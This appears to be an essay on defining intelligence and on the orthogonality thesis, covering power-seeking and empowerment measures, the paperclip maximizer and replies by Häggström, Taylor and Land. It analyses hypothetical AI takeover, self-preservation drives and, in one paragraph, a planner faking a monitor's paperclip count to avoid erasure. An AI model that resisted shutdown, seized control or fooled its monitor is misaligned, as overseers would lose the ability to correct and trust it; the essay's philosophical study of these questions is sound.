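*Role Play with Large Language Models* (Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, 2023) describes a model playing twenty questions. The model says that it has thought of an object, answers the user's questions, and finally reveals the object. If the user regenerates the last reply, the model may name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A human player would have had one object in mind. The example suggests that the model hadn't settled on an object before revealing it, though it doesn't prove that the model has no goals.

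If the simulator view is correct, "how intelligent is it?" could be asked about the model or about the character it simulates. Given the first half of a weak student's essay, an excellent predictor should write a second half with the kinds of mistakes the student would make. The model would then score low on a test of correct answers, because the character would, but high on a test of prediction. To get correct answers, the user has to supply a text that a competent person would be expected to continue, which amounts to giving the model a goal as input.

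Training sets a goal for the model in the sense of a standard, since it changes the model to reduce its prediction error, but the model doesn't necessarily hold this goal itself. When the training text is fixed in advance, for example, nothing rewards a model for making the world easier to predict. But developers usually then train models to complete tasks and to play one consistent assistant. Huang and colleagues excluded such models because they no longer predict arbitrary text. The simulator view is less convincing for these models, which are the ones most people use.

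### Aims that suit almost any goal

Unlike a predictor, an agent can choose what to find out, and it could do so with knowledge as its only goal. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents keep AIXI's hypotheses about the world but replace its reward with a measure of learning. In his first version, from 2011, the agent looked for observations it had thought unlikely. This works in a world without chance, but in a world with chance the agent would never stop watching a machine that prints random digits. Orseau, Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter corrected this in 2013 by measuring how much an observation is likely to change the weights of the hypotheses.

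Suppose such an agent has two equally likely hypotheses and two buttons. One button tosses a coin that the agent knows is fair, and the other reveals which hypothesis is true. Each result carries one bit of surprise, but the agent learns about its world only from the second button.

*Empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is a measure of control instead of knowledge:

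$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action (or series of actions), $S'$ is what it later observes, and $I$ is the number of bits that the action conveys about the observation. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about. A robot that can step in four directions or stay put has a one-step empowerment of $\log_2 5$, or 2.3 bits, in the middle of a room. In a corner it has three possible results and 1.6 bits, and in a cupboard where it can't move, it has zero bits.

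Alexander Turner and colleagues defined power in terms of goals in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021):

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right]$$

$R$ is a reward function drawn at random, $V^*_R(s)$ is the most reward an agent can expect under it when starting in situation $s$, and $\gamma$ is the factor that discounts later rewards. Power is the average value that an agent could attain over many possible goals. Suppose a hallway leads to three rooms, the agent can stay in any of them for good, and a random goal gives each room an independent value between 0 and 1. The best of three such values averages 3/4, while a hallway with a single room offers an average of 1/2. For a patient agent, these averages are approximately the power of the two positions. But if every goal gave the single room a value of 0.9, that hallway would offer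 more power, so this average needs weights for the goals too.

An agent that pursues knowledge, empowerment or power still has a goal, because it ranks outcomes and can fail. Unusually, it pursues for its own sake something that most agents want as a means. The philosopher Nick Land treats intelligence itself as an aim of this kind. Such an agent also uses its gains differently. A knowledge-seeker might burn down a house to see how the fire spreads, and an agent that wanted only options would never use one up to get something else.

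These quantities might still help to *define* intelligence, even if agents that pursue them have goals. Knowledge is the most promising, because learning efficiently takes skill and the results are useful for many purposes. Empowerment and power have a more basic problem because they describe an agent's position rather than the agent itself. Turner's formula assumes perfect play, so two agents in the same hallway have the same power even if one is far more intelligent, and Muehlhauser's ten-billion-dollar gift would presumably give him much more power. Replacing the best attainable value with the value that a particular agent actually attains when given each goal would measure the agent, but the result would be a goal-averaged definition much like Goertzel's.

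### Before there is an agent

Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, object that all these measures take their starting point for granted. Legg and Hutter's definition, for example, starts with an agent, an environment, a boundary between them and a goal, but doesn't explain where these came from. Intelligent agents don't appear ready-made, and Weinbaum and Veitas think general intelligence begins well before problem solving, when problems first take shape. They argue that a single universal goal wouldn't help, because any action that served one part of it would harm another.

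Weinbaum and Veitas propose that intelligence is the process by which agents and their goals form together. They call this process *individuation*, a term from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon. It starts from an incompatibility, when parts of a system pose problems for each other. For example, two people may have to act together but disagree about how. As they argue, each changes the other, and they may end up with a shared aim that neither had at the start. If they don't share a language, they first have to work out what each other's signals mean, such as whether a strong hug is friendly or a threat. Weinbaum and Veitas apply the same idea to cells that develop into an organism and to species that evolve together. They say that evolution deserves the name "general intelligence" more than anything else does.

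Part of their criticism of Legg and Hutter is mistaken. They say that the agent can't change its environment and that the definition excludes environments containing other intelligent agents. But an environment in universal intelligence can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so it can include any opponent a program could simulate, even one whose aims change during play. Their criticism of how the definition treats the tested agent's own goals is sounder. A physicist may start work in a laboratory with no interest in metals and find her research question there. A measure that fixes her goal at the start doesn't count her ability to find a good one.

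Even so, how an agent came about and how intelligent it is now are different questions. An optician can test an eye without knowing how it grew. Weinbaum and Veitas largely accept this, since they offer their account as a complement to the usual definition. So their account doesn't provide a goal-free way to compare finished agents, which is needed to rank the physicist and the beaver.

The account also excludes very little. Weinbaum and Veitas allow that galaxies, rivers and wars have some limited intelligence, because these too are individuals that take shape over time. This concept falls short of Carnap's standards in two ways, because it is far from the everyday concept and it isn't exact. They admit that the fewer assumptions one makes, the harder it is to be formal, and they say open-ended intelligence is a concept that "can never be spoken of clearly". They also hold that nobody can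 deduce the outcome of individuation in advance or infer it from similar cases, which leaves little to test.

Describing open-ended systems in terms of problems and solutions reintroduces standards of success. Weinbaum and Veitas call organisms "highly optimized solutions" to problems that become apparent only afterwards. An argument between two partners can end in agreement or in a fight that breaks up the partnership. Both remove the tension, but calling only the agreement a solution requires a preference for systems that hold together. A researcher could try to measure open-ended development by counting the new kinds of problem that a population of organisms or programs solves over time, but she would have to decide what counts as a new problem and as a solution.

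## The paperclip maximizer: does intelligence include judging one's goals?

A physicist uses her intelligence to find a good research question. It is less clear whether someone who spends her life on a worthless question lacks intelligence, or only judgment about what to want. The extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an imagined machine that surpasses every person at science, planning and persuasion, and whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) describes how it would turn the entire world, including every human being, into paperclips.

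If such a machine would be highly intelligent, then a good definition of intelligence should be goal-neutral. People who find the example absurd may mean that "intelligent" is the wrong word for the machine, that nobody could build it, or that it wouldn't keep its goal for long. A definition can settle only the first of these objections.

### Skill with means

Bostrom takes intelligence to be roughly "the capacity for instrumental reasoning", as Müller and Cannon (2021) quote him in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. This means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end, whatever the end may be. In classical decision theory, an agent with this skill chooses the action

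$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o P(o \mid a)\, U(o)$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent takes action $a$, and $U(o)$ is the value it gives to that outcome. The machine's intelligence, in Bostrom's sense, lies in the forecasts $P$ and the search for the best action. Its final goal lies in $U$. Someone could replace a $U$ that counts paperclips with one that counts healthy forests, and the machine's forecasts of steel prices and rainfall would be as good as before. The definition is therefore goal-neutral, unlike universal intelligence, which gives low scores to agents that ignore its rewards.

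The orthogonality thesis depends on a definition like this, which keeps good goals out of the meaning of "intelligent", but it doesn't follow from the definition. Whether skilled planners differ in their goals is a question of fact. They might all turn out to care about similar things, just as tall people usually weigh more even though "tall" doesn't mean "heavy".

Yudkowsky argues that intelligence need not include judging one's goals. Suppose that aliens credibly offered to pay us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them. We would estimate how many paperclips each policy would produce and look for one with a high number, and a machine that wanted paperclips for their own sake would do the same. This is good evidence that the skill doesn't depend on the motive. It is weaker evidence that a mind could have paperclips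 as its only final goal, because the people in the example want the money for ordinary human reasons.

### Efficient machines with odd goals

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower thesis because he thinks the original is false if taken literally. Some goals are about the agent's own intelligence. An earlier version of the paper mentions an agent that wants to be an idiot. It might start out brilliant but wouldn't stay that way, and it is hard to see how it could have become brilliant. Armstrong also excludes goals that would cripple any agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down or twenty years to check. He claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

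An intelligent agent that wants to become stupid is an exception to the orthogonality thesis, but it isn't a problem for Bostrom's definition of intelligence. Such an agent can exist, though it won't stay intelligent for long. Before it acts on its goal, it plans as well as an otherwise identical agent that wants paperclips, so both score the same under a goal-neutral definition.

The thesis would be too easy to prove if it ignored efficiency. AIXI can pursue any goal expressible as a reward signal, but it needs infinite computation. Armstrong therefore uses "intelligent" to mean efficient, that is, able to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources, and asks whether an efficient agent with a given goal could exist in our world.

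He imagines an agent with unlimited resources and some goal $G$, which has to design an efficient real-world machine with the same goal. If it succeeded, the machine could exist even though the agent could not. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that for some $G$, no efficient real-world algorithm has that goal. Then the unlimited agent must fail, as must a human society with a million years and every incentive to build the machine, and no training or evolution could produce it. A rich and highly motivated society couldn't even achieve $G$ by its own efforts, because the society would itself be an efficient algorithm with that goal.

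These consequences sound outrageous, but Armstrong admits that they all follow from the claim that no efficient algorithm exists. They mostly show how much that claim implies, without giving independent evidence against it. The example of a society is different, because real societies have built pyramids and sent people to the Moon, which shows that large, capable systems can pursue unusual projects. Whether a society has a *final* goal is harder to say. Armstrong's informal test is whether a system reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points, and a pyramid-building kingdom might pass it even if most of the builders worked only for food.

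The earlier version also describes a way to give a machine almost any goal. Someone holding a gun to your head can make you work hard at almost anything without changing how intelligent you are. A designer could build the same kind of threat into a single program by combining a capable planner whose goal is to survive with a simple monitor that counts paperclips and threatens to erase the planner if the count is too low. The monitor doesn't need to be clever, but a planner much cleverer than the monitor might find it easier to fake the count than to make the paperclips, and the whole program would then be pursuing a different goal.

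Yudkowsky distinguishes the claim that such agents can exist from a strong form of the thesis, on which a strange goal adds no difficulty beyond what the goal itself requires. Suppose a planner compares a million plans and takes a millisecond to forecast the result of each, or about 17 minutes in total. If counting the paperclips in each forecast takes a microsecond, the goal adds one second. Now suppose the planner wants a giant hanging mobile of paperclips that will swing in a particular rhythm for a century, and checking each design takes an hour. The goal then adds a million hours, or about 114 years, unless the planner finds a quick way to discard bad designs. This delay is consistent with the strong form, because anyone paid to build the mobile would face it too. The strong form would be false if a machine that wanted the mobile for its own sake needed longer than an equally able machine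 working for pay.

### One word in two premises

Müller and Cannon, two philosophers, accept that instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal, can serve any goal. They object to how a well-known argument uses this fact to conclude that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's existence. The argument's first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. According to Müller and Cannon, the first premise is about *general* intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater in nearly every domain of interest, while the second is about *instrumental* intelligence. Both premises may be true, but the conclusion doesn't follow if they are about different kinds of intelligence. Saying that general intelligence includes instrumental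 intelligence doesn't repair the argument, because the orthogonality thesis would then cover only part of a superintelligence's abilities.

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the second premise looks doubtful, because people can reflect on their goals and sometimes revise them, and a more intelligent being should be able to do so too. If both are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because it considers only the game. A dangerous version would have to notice that it can't win if someone switches it off, or that it could bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine able to see this much would not also see that some things matter more than winning at Go.

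One argument compares a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war. But the general is still reasoning about means. She gives up the battle to win the war, and she never asks whether the war is worth winning. The example shows that a capable planner has to revise its *instrumental* goals, which defenders of the orthogonality thesis already accept.

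Häggström, a mathematician, replies that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence, as long as there is enough of it. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, but whether it would *believe* the claim depends on what the claim means and whether it is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone isn't bad as long as it doesn't reduce the number of wins, and a more intelligent player will be less likely to believe that it is.

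Müller and Cannon list four ways in which a superintelligence might keep a bizarre goal. It might be unable to reflect on its goals, it might be able to but never do so, it might reflect without revising them, or it might revise them without acting on the revision. Häggström rules out the inability to reflect, because a superintelligence can do whatever people can. He also rules out revising without acting, because in AI theory a goal is whatever the system acts to achieve. He leaves open how often a superintelligence would reflect, but argues that reflection would rarely lead it to revise its final goal.

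His reason is that comparing two goals requires a standard. When the paperclip maximizer considers protecting ecosystems instead, it still wants paperclips, so it asks which goal would lead to more of them. If it expects a trillion paperclips from keeping its goal and a million from switching, it keeps its goal. The same reasoning can also favour a switch. Suppose a more powerful AI that can read the machine's code offers to maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips if the machine adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the machine refuses, the other AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. The paperclip maximizer then changes its final goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

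The evidence from people fits this account better than Müller and Cannon suggest. When a woman gives up a promising career to look after her father, she judges one of her goals by another. People have many goals, and by reflecting they can see when two conflict and which matters more. A machine with one exact goal has no other goal to judge it by. Häggström goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that our flexibility is a symptom of confusion about what we want, since someone can have several goals without being confused about any of them.

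Reflecting on a goal therefore doesn't require being moved to change it. An anthropologist can predict what a code of honour requires better than the people who live by it, without feeling bound by it. A physicist can discover that her love of metals began with one inspiring teacher and love them no less. If ethics is among the "domains of interest", a paperclip maximizer could write the best ethics papers in the world and get full marks for them. A definition that also required it to *behave* ethically would no longer be goal-neutral. We can call a swindler brilliant without calling him wise, because "wise" implies good judgment about ends as well as means.

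Müller and Cannon would be right about what a superintelligence would do if objective moral truths existed, a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them moved it to act. Häggström calls this combination a tall order, since philosophers dispute every part of it. A machine could work out that killing everyone violates the Ten Commandments without being motivated to obey them. But he accepts that all three conditions may hold, and that this would defeat most of his reasoning.

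Häggström also accepts that one of his answers is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström replied that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier. The same reply can be made about any change of mind. If every revision shows that the machine had a deeper goal all along, then "final goals don't change on reflection" is true by definition and can't be used to predict what any machine will do.

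### Beliefs and goals that don't come apart

Häggström's argument also assumes that the machine has a precise goal, separate from its beliefs. In 2024 Jessica Taylor, who writes about the theory of agents, argued that real minds don't divide this way. She rejects both the strong form of orthogonality and the "diagonal" view that all final goals converge as intelligence increases, and calls her own position the *obliqueness thesis*. She thinks agents have components that are partly belief and partly value, and that these shift as the agent thinks more, without all converging.

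One of her arguments starts from limited computing power. Choosing by the formula for $a^*$ requires consistent probabilities and a consistent ranking of outcomes, and no real agent can calculate them all in a complicated world. Less intelligent agents will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny for each improvement. After three swaps, they have the drink they started with and three pence less. A more intelligent agent would tend to notice such loops and remove them, so what an agent wants depends on how intelligent it is.

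This is a fair objection to the idea that intelligence and goals vary completely independently. But consistency limits only the form of an agent's preferences, so one agent can want paperclips with perfect consistency and another can want forests. Someone with circular preferences among drinks also lacks a goal in the strict sense of a standard that ranks outcomes. Taylor's argument therefore counts against a brilliant agent with circular preferences more than against a brilliant paperclip maximizer.

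She illustrates the mixture of belief and value with *logical induction*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It works like a betting market in which the traders are programs. Some statements can never be proved or disproved, and the algorithm's final probabilities for them are partly arbitrary, as a final goal is supposed to be. But nobody can identify all these statements in advance, and their probabilities keep changing for a long time as the algorithm makes them consistent with those of other statements. If agents had to work out their values in a similar way, further thought would change those values but wouldn't necessarily lead every agent to the same ones.

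There is also a mathematical reason why we can't separate an agent's beliefs from its values by observing its choices. Those choices depend on probabilities multiplied by utilities, so doubling the relative probability of every rainy outcome and halving its utility leaves every choice unchanged. For example, if taking an umbrella has a utility of 6 when it rains and −4 when it doesn't, an agent will make the same choice if the 6 becomes 3 and it considers the odds of rain twice as high.

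| | Probability of rain | Value of the umbrella in rain | Cost of the umbrella in dry weather | Expected value of taking it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1/2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Bert | 2/3 | 3 | 4 | 2/3 |

Both take the umbrella, and they would agree on every other choice if Bert always cared half as much about what happens in the rain. An observer can still tell them apart by counting rainy days. If it rains half the time, Bert is the worse forecaster. But some beliefs can't be tested, in this way or any other. This is awkward for the goal-neutral reading, because the instruction to "change the goal and hold the abilities fixed" is clear only if something distinguishes the goal from the abilities. The code does this for a program that contains a separate $U$, but Taylor doubts that anything does it for a brain.

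Taylor's argument from changing concepts is her strongest against the paperclip maximizer. People state goals in terms of things they believe exist, and more intelligent agents tend to revise their beliefs about what exists. A machine that starts with an office worker's idea of a paperclip and then learns physics has to decide which arrangements of atoms count as paperclips. She knows of no satisfactory general method for translating an old goal into new concepts.

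Vagueness of this kind does little harm in ordinary life. Someone who learns that water is made of hydrogen and oxygen still wants a drink when she is thirsty. The vagueness matters much more for a maximizer, because borderline cases may take the fewest resources to make. If a clip a thousandth of the usual length, width and thickness still counts, the steel in one ordinary paperclip will make a billion of them. Almost everything the machine does then depends on whether it counts such clips, which its original goal didn't settle. This shows that "the same goal at a higher level of intelligence" may not specify a single goal, though it doesn't show that an intelligent agent can't want paperclips.

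Taylor adds that some goals fit some minds better than others, because a goal takes fewer bits to specify if it reuses concepts the mind already has. A mind built to learn, for example, needs hardly any extra code to want knowledge. This would make some combinations of mind and goal more common, but a paperclip maximizer would still need no more code than its skills and its goal together require. Taylor's rough guess is that intelligence very nearly determines values, about three degrees off the diagonal, though she says it is unclear what this number measures. Her arguments make the strong form doubtful but do little to challenge the claim that agents like the paperclip maximizer can exist.

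### Gandhi's pill

Nick Land holds something closer to the diagonal view. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had pointed out that self-preservation, efficiency, resources and creativity are useful for almost any goal. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes Land's claim that these drives are the only real purposes, because nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. He ranks intelligence's drive to improve itself highest.

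Even if Land is right about where values come from, his conclusion doesn't follow. A taste for sweet food presumably began as a means to survival, but someone who now eats cake for its own sake, against her doctor's advice, has a final goal that isn't survival. If means regularly turn into ends, we would expect many different ends.

Land's other argument adapts a well-known thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing now and can foresee what he would do. Land imagines a pill that would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he can't foresee, since only someone who had taken it could think the changes through. For Land, whether to take it depends on whether we trust anything above intelligence as a guide to what to do. He thinks refusing is self-defeating, because anyone who argues against more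 thought has to use thought to do it.

One reader of Land's essays objected that Gandhi has more than two options. He could look for other ways to become more intelligent and choose the one least likely to overturn his values. He could first try to work out what it means to preserve a value, or which methods of philosophy are likely to reach correct conclusions. Taylor answered that the pill stands for thinking in general, and that in practice a lot of thinking about ethics does change people's values. The reader replied that some people think about ethics at length and decide to keep their values, and that nobody knows whether *correct* thinking would change them.

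The pill is a poor stand-in for thinking because a drug, like a blow to the head, can change values without giving any reasons. If Gandhi woke up indifferent to violence, he couldn't easily tell whether he had seen through an error or suffered a side effect. Using thought to limit thought is not self-defeating. For example, a doctor who works out that her patient will die within minutes without surgery has good reason to stop deliberating and operate.

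### What would survive

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* draws on Land but makes a claim that evidence could count against. The essay accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that intelligence doesn't lead to human morality, but argues that long competition between self-improving agents would be unlikely to produce such a goal. A paperclip maximizer would have to keep translating "paperclip" into new concepts, protect the goal after learning that it was an accident of training, and reject changes that would make it more adaptable. It argues that rivals that simply wanted more intelligence and options would win because they wouldn't have these burdens.

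Even a small disadvantage in growth can matter over a long enough time. If the rivals grow by 10 per cent a year and the paperclip maximizer by 9.9 per cent, the rivals will have grown about 2.5 times as much as the maximizer after a thousand years and 94 times as much after five thousand. But a patient paperclip maximizer could put every resource into growth and leave the paperclips until later, so its only disadvantage would be having to maintain its goal. The essay accepts that such an agent can do science "for now", but replies that what matters is whether the agent's motives hold up through many changes of concept.

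The rivals have the same difficulty, though. "Intelligence" is much harder to define than "paperclip". An agent devoted to increasing its own intelligence would have to decide which problems count, how much weight to give each and how many resources to use, and it would have to translate the answer whenever its concepts changed. If it avoided this by pursuing whatever helped it survive, its goal would be survival.

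A reader of the essay pointed out that ants are very successful without being clever, because they suit their surroundings. If small programs can copy themselves easily and take useful parts from each other, huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few brilliant ones. The reply was that ants aren't competing with us to control the future, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. The second claim seems too confident, given how well bacteria have adapted to antibiotics.

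The essay takes another objection more seriously, that a machine with a foolish goal needs to win only once. If it gained control early enough, it could prevent further competition. The essay answers that staying in control would be extremely demanding, since the machine would have to watch for new threats, repair itself and police its descendants. This is a good reason to expect the winner to remain intelligent, but not to expect it to stop wanting paperclips, because a paperclip maximizer would do all these things to protect its paperclips.

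Human history also provides mixed evidence. The essay argues that when evolution attached crude drives to a general intelligence, the drives broadened, so that a primate's wish for status eventually led to rockets and abstract mathematics. People's goals have moved a long way from survival and reproduction, which counts against the idea of a goal that never changes. But they have moved in many directions, including towards gambling in Las Vegas, and not only towards more intelligence.

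According to the essay, evidence against its view would include AI systems that keep their literal training targets through large changes in their concepts, and agents with rigid, narrow goals that regularly beat agents devoted to intelligence. These are predictions about which agents last, and they could come true without changing what "intelligent" means. If two equally able machines compete, one might lose because it used a tenth of its steel for paperclips while the other used all of its steel for computers. The loser planned just as well, but its goal left less steel for computers. Calling it less intelligent because it lost would mean measuring intelligence by survival, and by that standard bacteria would again do better than the physicist.
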